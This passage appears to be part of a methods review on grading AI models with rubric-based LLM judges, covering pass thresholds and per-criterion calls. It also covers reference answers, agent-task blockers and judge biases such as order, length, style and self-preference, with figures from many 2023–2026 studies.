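GPT-Rosalind leads GPT-5.5 by 5.7 percentage points on average score and by 10.4 on pass rate. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points but passed less than 20% of the time. The average score credits this partial progress, while the pass rate comes closer to showing how often someone could use the result.

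A shared 70% pass threshold works well only if 70% means roughly the same thing on every task, and in LifeSciBench it doesn't. On the cervical-cancer task, a complete answer with two therapies may barely pass, while on the PILRA task an answer with the wrong conclusion can pass easily. Setting a threshold for each task would be more work, but an expert could do it by scoring a few answers that are just good enough to use and a few that aren't. Evaluators can also publish pass rates at neighbouring thresholds, such as six and eight points out of ten, so that readers can see whether a ranking depends on choosing seven.

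### One call or one call per criterion

The evaluator also has to decide how to give the rubric to the judge. The FrontierScience judge receives the whole rubric in one call, reasons about each item and returns the total points. LifeSciBench's grader assesses each criterion independently. Separate assessment should keep a good impression of one part from affecting the marks for another, and it makes the judge less likely to skip an item. But with one call per criterion, grading one response to each LifeSciBench task would take 19,020 calls instead of 750.

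*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study from April 2026, favours the single call, though its evidence is weaker for long, expert-written rubrics. The study compared five grading methods with expert scores on 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and records of AI agents attempting six DNA-ordering tasks. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study measured error as the average distance between the judge's and the experts' scores as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.10 means one point out of ten.

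"Criteria decomposition" was tested on the essays and the harmful requests. Another model, o4-mini, split a general grading scale into a tree of smaller criteria, and a program set the weights using machine-written examples. With all five judges, this did worse than a single call on both sets. With GPT-4.1 judging the harmful requests, the error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. This is good evidence against letting a model break up a general scale in this way, but it doesn't count for much against LifeSciBench, where experts wrote the separate criteria for each task.

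The biology questions are a closer match, because each came with its own expert list of 1 to 22 items. Here the researchers didn't test decomposition. They compared a single call for the whole list with one call for each item:

| Judge | Error with one call | Error with one call per item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
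| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Separate calls did better with three of the five judges, and the single call did better with the two larger OpenAI models. With only 48 questions, most of these differences are within the margin of error. On the DNA-ordering records, the single call had the lower error with every judge.

Dev and colleagues' main result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the single-call method with baseline judges that also graded in a single call, so it doesn't help with this choice. The baselines were Prometheus, an older model fine-tuned for grading, and the very small GPT-4.1 nano. The reduction therefore shows the benefit of a better judge model.

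The study has two other limits that matter for grading research answers today. First, the researchers left out reasoning models because they cost more, took longer and gave less repeatable results. If larger judges cope better with a full list, as the table suggests, a reasoning judge such as GPT-5 may have even less need for separate calls, but the study didn't test this. Second, LifeSciBench's rubrics average 25 criteria, more than the longest list in the study, and very few of the biology questions had lists near that length. This matters because the error with separate calls fell as the lists grew.

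Dev and colleagues recommend a single call as the default, and suggest trying separate calls when the judge is a small model or the list of criteria is long. In a single call, it is sensible to have the judge return a separate verdict for each criterion and a program add them up. This costs little more than asking for a total, prevents arithmetic mistakes, and lets an expert check individual verdicts. For a long rubric, the evaluator can grade a sample with a single call and with separate calls, and see which is closer to the experts' marks.

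### Tying criteria to steps

A judge can also record where in the response it found the evidence for each verdict. Xie and colleagues wanted this information for training, because rewarding a whole response also rewards its mistakes. They had a model check every step in solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, and found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with the right final answer, while 49.9% were right in solutions with a wrong final answer.

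Their judge, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI, receives the problem, the rubric and the solution in one call. For each criterion, it returns a verdict on whether the solution satisfies the criterion and the number of the most closely related step. To test the judge, two of the researchers graded 664 criteria across 100 solutions. They agreed with the judge on 89.3% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76. When both the humans and the judge chose a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

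The 10.7% rate of disagreement on verdicts is close to the rate that produces a one-point error in the threshold example. Grading the same solution again wouldn't help much, because most of the judge's mistakes would probably recur. When the researchers ran the judge ten times on each of ten solutions, its verdicts agreed with one another 98.3% of the time.

Naming the wrong step doesn't change the total, but it does affect any analysis of where candidates go wrong. If an evaluator reports that most failures occur in step three, roughly one in five of those attributions may point to a different step from the one a human would choose. Finding the wrong step may be even harder in science answers. Xie and colleagues tested the judge on mathematics solutions with numbered step headings, and say they haven't tested the method on scientific reasoning. An evaluator using step-level results in science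 should at least ask candidates to number their steps.

### Whole research projects

Rubrics are harder to apply when the candidate is an agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own. An agent may produce code, data and a paper, and the paper may describe results that the code never produced. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric with automatic checks to deal with this. Its 56 tasks come from the research projects of 42 physicists. The agent gets a short brief that doesn't specify a method, and has up to ten hours to produce numerical results and a manuscript.

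A program first compares the numbers with reference values that the agent can't see. A reviewer agent then reads the manuscript, the files and the record of the agent's work. It checks the *blockers*, requirements without which the work isn't scientifically valid. If the agent passes every automatic check and every blocker, the remaining criteria determine its score:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × mark) ÷ (2 × sum of weights)

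Each mark is 0, 1 or 2, and each weight is between 1 and 10. If any check or blocker fails, the score is zero.

In one task, the agent must find the laser setting at which a chain of atoms changes from a disordered to an ordered state. A program checks the setting, and the blockers cover the basic theory of the transition and of the atoms. The weighted criteria include the physical model (weight 8), the extrapolation from short chains (8), the synthesis of earlier work (5) and the use of key sources (2). If these were the only weighted criteria, marks of 2, 1, 1 and 2 out of 2 would give 100 × 33 ÷ 46, or about 72. The same manuscript would get zero if its laser setting were wrong. A similar rule would fail the cloning plan with the wrong joins.

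The blockers make a large difference to the results:

| Model | Passes automatic checks | Also passes all blockers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28.6% | 14.3% |

Each figure comes from 168 runs, three per task. Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 77 runs and also passed the blockers in 46 of those. Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right in 53 runs but passed the blockers in only 14 of them. An evaluation that checked only the numbers would have put Gemini 4 Argon roughly level with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra, and would not have shown how seldom its work met the other requirements.

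The ranking of the leading models depends mostly on how often they pass the checks and blockers, and much less on the weighted criteria. Opus 5.5 averaged 26.0 points across all its runs, counting failed runs as zero. Only 27.4% of its runs passed, so those must have averaged about 95 out of 100.

Under all-or-nothing rules, a single faulty criterion can also reduce a sound project's score to zero. Physicists read the records of 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra and found nine that should have passed. Correcting them raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. The reviewer agent had misapplied a correct rubric in only one of the nine. When task reviewers looked for such errors earlier, they often found tolerances that rejected a correct physical model, or instructions that agents could reasonably misread. An evaluator should therefore use few blockers and have an expert read a sample of the runs that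 fail on only one blocker.

You et al. also applied their rubrics to the task authors' own papers and manuscripts, which were available for 33 tasks and scored 96.2% on average. A low score would have been a clear warning that a rubric required something missing from the original research. A high score is less informative because the same physicist wrote both the paper and the rubric, and a different valid approach might score lower.

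The same audit found that agents often validated a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. A criterion that only requires "validation" would give them credit for this, which is another reason to be specific about checks.

Many real requests have no reference values and no expert who has already done the project. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) work for K-Dense, which sells a scientific agent, and built *K-Bench* from the opening messages of 178 of its users' sessions. Nine models worked on each request with the user's attached files. Three judge models open the files that each run produced and use one general rubric to score eight qualities, such as scientific accuracy and communication, and the work overall, each from 0 to 10. The benchmark has no automatic checks for correctness and no criteria written for individual tasks. A score of 8 means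 "a domain scientist would accept this work with minor edits".

Whether a model reached that threshold depended on the judge. The best model averaged 8.04 over the three judges, but zero, one or two models reached 8, depending on the judge. The strictest judge considered 22.2% of the runs fully successful and the most lenient 48.9%. The judges ranked the models similarly but disagreed about first place. A general rubric like this is therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether their work is good enough, and any claim that a model has reached an "acceptable" level should include at least the name of the judge.

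All nine models scored higher on communication, which averaged 7.33, than on scientific accuracy, which averaged 6.22. A single overall mark would have hidden this difference. It also mattered that the judges opened the files, because 47.9% of runs produced none. Those runs averaged 5.26 overall, compared with 6.68 for the rest. Some requests needed only a written reply, so a missing file isn't always a failure. Where the user asked for a file, a short program could confirm that it exists and opens before a judge reads the agent's description of it.

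## Choosing a judge that knows enough about the field

K-Bench's judges had a general rubric but no reference values, so they had to decide for themselves whether an agent's science was right. Similarly, a judge that grades a final answer without a reference usually has to solve the problem itself. If there is a written derivation, the judge can follow the steps, but it needs enough knowledge of the field to tell whether a cited theorem exists or a reaction rate is plausible.

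### When the judge makes the same mistake

Suppose a candidate answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. A judge without a reference answer solves each question and accepts the answers that match its solution. It rejects 10 of the 50 right answers because its own solution is wrong, and accepts 15 of the 50 wrong answers because it makes the same mistake as the candidate.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
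|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The measured score of 55% is only five points too high, but the judge grades 75 of the 100 answers correctly, and kappa is 0.5.

A gap in the judge's knowledge produces a false positive only when the judge makes the same mistake as the candidate. Suppose the judge can't solve 20 of the 50 questions that the candidate got wrong. On 15 of them it makes the same mistake and accepts the response. On the other five it makes a different mistake, so it correctly rejects the response, but for the wrong reason. If the judge's wrong answers were spread evenly over ten possible values, it would match the candidate on about two of the 20 questions instead of 15. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they are likely to share more mistakes than that. This would help explain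 why most of the errors that Chandak and colleagues found in judges without a reference were false positives.

Shared mistakes can also make a better candidate look worse. Suppose a new candidate answers those 15 questions correctly and gives the same answers as before to the rest. Its true score is 65%, but the judge still makes the old mistake and rejects all 15 correct answers, so the measured score falls from 55% to 40%.

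### Weak judges with references and strong judges without

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge's grading depends on its ability to answer the question. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. Forty of the questions came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a test for chat assistants, and the other 160 were new ones about business and finance. Three analysts marked each response as right or wrong using a reference solution. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

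Five of the six models then graded the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The researchers already knew which questions each judge could answer, because the same models had answered them as candidates. The table gives each judge's agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | No reference | Own answer | Human reference | No reference, questions it got wrong | Human reference, questions it got wrong |
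|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

When grading one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, agreed with the analysts more with a human reference (0.63) than GPT-4o did with no reference (0.48) or with its own answer as the reference (0.52). When the judges had to pick the right response out of two, GPT-4o with its own answers scored higher (0.64) than Qwen with a human reference (0.56).

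On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, a human reference raised its kappa from 0.21 to 0.67. With the reference, it did at least as well on these questions as on those it could answer (0.59), so its low kappa came from not knowing the right answer rather than from the responses being unusually hard to grade. Yi 1.5 34B was an exception, with a low kappa on both kinds of question when it had no reference.

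An overall figure can hide this weakness when the judge can answer most of the questions. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so the ones it couldn't answer had limited influence on its total. Such questions would affect the total far more on a benchmark built from questions that leading models fail. An evaluator can check each possible judge by having it take the test. If it fails a large share of the questions, it shouldn't grade them without reference answers.

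The references also have to be right. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the MT-Bench questions, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. To measure the effect of wrong references, Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references that they had deliberately altered to be wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.21 with a wrong reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question.

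Who wrote the reference mattered less. On the same questions, kappa was 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct, and 0.69 when people wrote the references, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Having an expert check a model's solution may therefore be enough, although a judge tends to favour its own responses more when the reference is its own answer.

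The analysts also worked from the human references, so judges that had those references had an advantage. The models are also old, and most of the questions are about finance. But the main pattern doesn't depend on how good GPT-4o was in 2025, because any judge will have some questions it can't answer and will need a reference for those.

### Advice that specialists would reject

Gaps in a judge's knowledge can affect its grading even when a question has no single right answer. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each field, the researchers wrote 25 requests that a client might make and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. The experts and GPT-4 chose the better answer to each request and explained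 why.

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |

Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement, so GPT-4's agreement with the experts was only about half as far above chance as the experts' agreement with each other. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised agreement by four points in both fields. With 25 requests per field, a single different verdict changes agreement by four points, so this is little evidence that the instruction works.

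The explanations are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected to an answer about the ketogenic diet that didn't warn a person with diabetes of its dangers. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like these. It tended to repeat details from the answers in its explanations and to treat longer answers as clearer, whereas the experts worried about overwhelming the client.

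When asked which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 56% of the time and with the psychologists 80%. Each figure is based on only about ten questions, so the difference may be noise. The study also measured preferences, and two experts can prefer different answers without either being wrong. GPT-4's failure to catch harmful advice is stronger evidence that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

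Law provides a similar case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Another language model graded their work, and its marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee.

### Proofs with and without a marking scheme

A judge that grades a proof has to know enough to check every step, and the evaluator can vary how much help the judge gets. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and inserted errors by hand, choosing each one to lose particular points under the marking scheme. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from zero to seven.

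They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which works like ordinary kappa but penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a grade four points off counts 16 times as much as a grade one point off. The two experts scored 0.76. The best model reached 0.53 without a reference solution or a marking scheme, and no model reached 0.70 even with both.

Giving judges the official solution raised kappa by only 0.06 on average, much less than references did in Krumdick and colleagues' study. Some smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 8B, did better without it. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the solution and produced hallucinated responses instead. Even a tiny model can compare "0 J/K" with another short answer, but a reference proof is useful only to a judge that can understand it and recognise a different valid proof.

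Using the same model better can make up some of the difference. In Ospanov and colleagues' method, the judge first writes a justification for every grade from zero to seven. It then rates how fair each grade looks over 16 rounds, returning more often to grades it has rated highly or rarely tried. The table shows weighted kappa for four judges that had the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Judge | One call | Most common grade in 16 calls | Defending each grade, 16 rounds |
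|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 27B improved a lot with no added mathematical knowledge, so part of their error came from how they arrived at a grade. Taking the most common of 16 grades helped much less, which makes sense if a judge repeats the same misunderstanding each time. With one call, three of the four judges graded proofs between 1.35 and 2.24 points too high on average, out of seven, while DeepSeek graded them 0.69 points too low.

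Those four aren't among the strongest models of late 2026, and 48 solutions to six problems is a small sample. The gap between 0.76 and the best judges with full help could be partly noise. The low scores without help are harder to explain as noise, and they are consistent with earlier work. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that struggling to solve a problem directly reduced a judge's ability to assess partial progress without a reference. The researchers also read the 20 cases where the judge and the human graders differed most, by at least four points. In 80% of them, the proof was well presented but contained a fundamental logical error.

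### Finding one bad step in a research report

Research agents are also difficult to judge because the judge has to find a mistake somewhere in a long record of searches, tool calls and text. To test this, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, took records and final reports from research agents and had a language model insert one known fault in one place, such as a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Two people with graduate-level expertise in language technology checked that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original.

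Each judge then scored both versions separately, and passed a case only if it gave the original a higher score. Of the 14 judges, the best on each kind of fault did as follows:

| Where the fault was | Cases | Best judge | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These percentages are the share of planted faults that changed the score in the right direction. They don't mean that the judges did no better than a coin toss, because a tie counts as a failure and a judge that overlooks the fault may well give both versions the same score. Qwen3 32B, for example, passed none of the reasoning cases, which would be almost impossible if it had been choosing at random.

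Some faults were much easier to notice than others. GPT-5.4 passed 90.9% of the cases with a structural fault in tool use, though there seem to have been only 11 of them. It passed 37.0% of the cases with a fault in how the work was grounded in its evidence. Grounding faults are probably the more important kind for an evaluator of scientific reports to notice.

Judges did considerably better when they assessed one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's score rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning faults, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9% on final reports. The judges' knowledge of the subject hadn't changed, so some of their earlier failures came from overlooking a small fault in a long document. Grading the whole document still worked better for certain faults, such as a report that drifts from the question. An evaluator may need both methods, and in *Time to REFLECT* the more accurate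 set-ups generally cost more.

### Newer models and research judgment

One objection is that the newest models know more than many of the people who would check them, and on questions with a definite answer, they often do. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath. Few mathematicians could solve such problems outside their own specialty. A judge that strong would share far fewer mistakes with an older candidate than GPT-4o did.

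A stronger judge makes old benchmarks safer to grade without reference answers, but it doesn't do the same for a new benchmark at the limit of what models know. Evaluators mostly want to test the newest models, and test makers discard questions that current models can already answer. The remaining questions are disproportionately ones that a judge of the same generation can't answer either.

Judging the quality of research is also a different skill from answering questions about the field. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and tested whether they could pick the one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. The final test has 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with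 an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models scored within the range expected from guessing.

The 77% figure comes from a test that leaves out most of the close calls. Before any discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept only the pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, researchers agreed 83% of the time.

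Fable 5's agreement with the researchers depended heavily on the kind of pair. It matched them on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts. Together with its overall score, this implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same prompt. The models' explanations suggest that this happened because the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its prompt, even though they and the researchers had been instructed not to. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so part of the failure can be corrected.

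Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of models means little, but the gap between the best model and the researchers is larger than the margin of error. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they are among the best models on general tests of agents.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models and 24 human experts design experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best human attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as the best model, Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

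The two results are compatible. In TasteVal, the model saw from each experiment whether its idea had worked, and the final score came from the outcome. In TASTE, the model had to assess a proposal that nobody had carried out, and it was scored against researchers' opinions. A low score means that the model can't yet stand in for those researchers as a judge, but it doesn't prove that the model would pick worse projects, because the researchers could be wrong. The gap between models and experts has narrowed most in answering hard questions, and on TasteVal's tasks the best model is now ahead of the experts at designing experiments. The gap in judging untested proposals was still wide in August 2026.

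### Remedies and their costs

The strongest remedy is to replace the judge with a *formal proof checker* such as Lean, a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. It can check a proof without being able to solve the problem, and it can't share the candidate's mistake. But the candidate has to write its proof in the checker's language, so the test also measures that skill. An expert also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass. *RefGrader* (2025) also notes that formal mathematics has limited data and coverage.

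Most scientific claims don't have a formal proof, but a program can test some of them by running the candidate's code on hidden data or comparing a predicted value with a measured one. Someone has to write and check a test for each task, but repeating it then takes little compute unless it involves a large simulation. The result covers only the parts of the answer that the test measures.

The next choice is a reference answer written by an expert. Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions took about an hour each to create, including the reference, so 200 similar questions would take about 200 hours. If an expert would otherwise need ten minutes to grade each response, grading one candidate on all 200 questions would take about 33 hours, and creating the questions and references would take about as long as grading six candidates. Research questions take longer, since an expert may need several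 hours just to solve one. Having experts verify a model's solution takes less time, but they have to check it carefully because wrong references do so much harm.

A marking scheme helps when the judge has to award partial credit, but it takes more work on top of preparing the reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues describe writing a good scheme without a reference solution as an unsolved problem, but a model can draft one when a solution exists. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, o3 was off by an average of 1.16 points with a scheme from Gemini and 1.20 with one it had written itself. The prompt should also allow other valid methods. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells the judge to treat the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script".

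Tools can fill narrower gaps. A judge with a calculator makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, and one with literature search can look up a melting point or check that a cited paper exists. Neither tool helps if the judge has misunderstood the problem. On the nitrogen question, a judge with Python could confirm 2.89 J/K and still leave out the surroundings. Tools also make each verdict slower and more expensive, and a judge that searches the web may reach a different verdict if it grades the same answer again later.

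If the task has no test or usable reference, experts have to do the grading. This option comes last because the evaluator has to pay for it again with every new candidate, not because experts are less reliable than a judge with tools. Szymanski and colleagues paid each expert $75 for 25 comparisons with written reasons, or $3 per comparison, which is cheap for this kind of work. TASTE needed much more time. For every five prompts, four researchers each spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals and another hour discussing them. The 45 prompts took about 90 hours of work in total, or roughly one hour for each pair in the final test. The discussion took 36 of those hours, but an evaluator who skips it to save money risks getting labels on which experts barely agree.

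## Finding and reducing bias and instability

Even a judge that is accurate on the subject matter can raise or lower a mark for reasons unrelated to the science. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported that the order and length of answers influenced judges, and that judges might favour their own answers. They tested GPT-4 and older models, so an evaluator needs newer measurements and, ideally, a test of the particular judge.

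### Order

When a judge compares two answers, its choice can depend on which one comes first in the prompt. According to research cited in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), language models tend to make the best use of information at the beginning and end of a text, and their attention leans towards earlier text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. This is probably because the content then gives the judge little reason to prefer either answer.

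To test for order bias, an evaluator can have the judge compare 200 pairs of answers and then repeat every comparison in the opposite order. Suppose the judge picks the same answer both times in 150 pairs and changes its choice in the other 50, a reversal rate of 25%. In 40 of those 50 pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, and in 10 it picks whichever comes second. Random reversals would split about evenly, so this result suggests a preference for the first position.

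Some studies instead report how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. In this example, the first answer wins 230 of 400 comparisons, or 57.5%, a bias of 7.5 points. If the reversals had split evenly, 25 favoring the first answer and 25 the second, the bias would be zero, but the judge would still have reversed its choice on a quarter of the pairs. Evaluators should therefore publish both the bias and the reversal rate.

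Random variation alone can't explain a reversal rate well above 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) consider a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order. Its reversal rate is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. Google's Gemma 2, one of the four older open model families they tested, reversed its choice on 78.8% of pairs. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would have about the same rate.

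The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and discards any real preference the judge had on the reversed pairs. Grading one answer at a time avoids comparing answers, but the order of the criteria in a rubric can still affect the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), even the least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked a different answer first on 21% to 38% of prompts when researchers balanced the order of the criteria instead of keeping it fixed. Shuffling the criteria at random is an easy precaution.

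Order bias varies widely among recent judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On chat questions, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The study also used JudgeBench, a harder test that includes mathematics and coding answers that are objectively right or wrong. It counted how often 16 of the judges reversed their choice when the answers were swapped. The median reversal rate was 9% on the chat questions and 17% on JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on JudgeBench.

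The direction of order bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries changed with the order of presentation. It picked the summary shown second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and the one shown first in both orders for only one. An evaluator therefore can't correct for order bias by assuming that it always favors the first answer.

### Length

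A judge shows length bias when it gives extra credit for words that add nothing. A longer answer may still deserve a higher mark if it covers more. A judge may learn the bias from training examples in which the longer answer was usually the better one. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in one of four judges, Skywork, and suggests that differences in training may explain this.

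The evaluator can test for length bias by padding answers. Suppose they take 100 wrong responses, write a longer version of each that only repeats its points, and have an expert confirm that the science hasn't changed. The judge passes 8 of the short versions and 17 of the long ones. If 11 responses went from fail to pass and 2 went the other way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if padding had no effect.

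For questions with a short answer, grading only the marked final answer removes most of the bias toward longer responses. For longer work, the evaluator can set a length limit, write specific criteria and deduct points for incorrect additions. Publishing the average response length next to each score lets readers see when a model with a small lead also writes twice as much.

Recent measurements disagree about how much an answer's length affects the verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on the chat questions, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in medicine. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, after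 adjusting for the model that wrote it and its position in the list. In simulated consultations, the rise was between 1.66 and 3 places.

The chat result comes from a single prompt and one way of measuring length bias, and the paper warns against generalising it. The medical result doesn't isolate the effect of padding, because the longer answers may have contained more useful advice, and completeness was one of the scoring criteria. In another experiment, which Ansari and colleagues cite, some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the researchers had matched those answers with unrelated questions, which is harder to explain by quality.

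### Confident or authoritative style

A judge may also give higher scores to answers that sound certain, use technical vocabulary or list references, even when their claims are no better. Good scientific writing often has these features, so a judge that can't check the content may rely on them. In Ospanov and colleagues' study of olympiad proofs, most of the judges' largest errors involved well-presented proofs with a fundamental logical mistake.

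A test for style bias needs a plain and a confident version of each wrong answer, with the same claims and final answer. If the judge passes 9 of 100 plain versions and 18 of 100 confident ones, an expert has to confirm that the rewriting left the claims and final answer unchanged before the evaluator attributes the difference to style. Any added references should be real and relevant, because an invented one would justify a lower mark.

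*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested how changes to students' short answers to science questions affected grading by Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model. Paraphrasing the answers made little difference to the model's accuracy, but automatically replacing words with synonyms reduced it more than any other change tested. Some synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so some of the lower marks were justified.

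To reduce style bias, the evaluator can tie marks to specific claims and tell the judge to quote the passage that earns each point. The evaluator can also have a second model rewrite each response as a plain list of claims before grading. This removes the tone, but the second model may also omit or correct an error in the response, so someone should compare a sample of the lists with the originals.

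Style bias is harder to measure than order bias because rewriting an answer to sound more confident may also strengthen its claim, whereas swapping the order of two answers leaves their content unchanged. The result of a style test therefore applies mainly to the kind of rewriting the evaluator used.

### Preference for the judge's own family

*Self-preference* means that a judge gives its own answers more credit than they deserve. It can extend to answers from models in the same family, such as a larger or smaller model from the same company.

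Judges may prefer answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, and found that the average piece of text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable as text from another family. When they allowed for this, the statistical effect of family fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because predictable text might also be better by the judge's standards. Recognising a company's name doesn't seem to be the main cause, because self-preference fell slightly when Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with the model that wrote it.

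A judge may give its own model family higher scores because it is biased or because that family's answers are better. A stronger test of bias compares false-positive rates, meaning how often the judge passes wrong answers from its own family and from other models. Suppose the evaluator collects 300 wrong answers from each group, and the judge passes 36 from its own family (12%) and 18 from other models (6%). The six-point gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence of bias. The same percentages would be much weaker evidence with only 100 answers in each group.

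The wrong answers also have to be equally hard to detect. A model's own wrong answers tend to come from questions it can't solve, and it may accept them because it makes the same mistake again as a judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats a wrong answer to the same question from a model of similar ability.

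When nobody knows which answers are right, an evaluator can keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. The table shows five of the eight judges:

| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked the same answer | Comparisons won by its own answer | Own score minus other judges' score (0–5 scale) |
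|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
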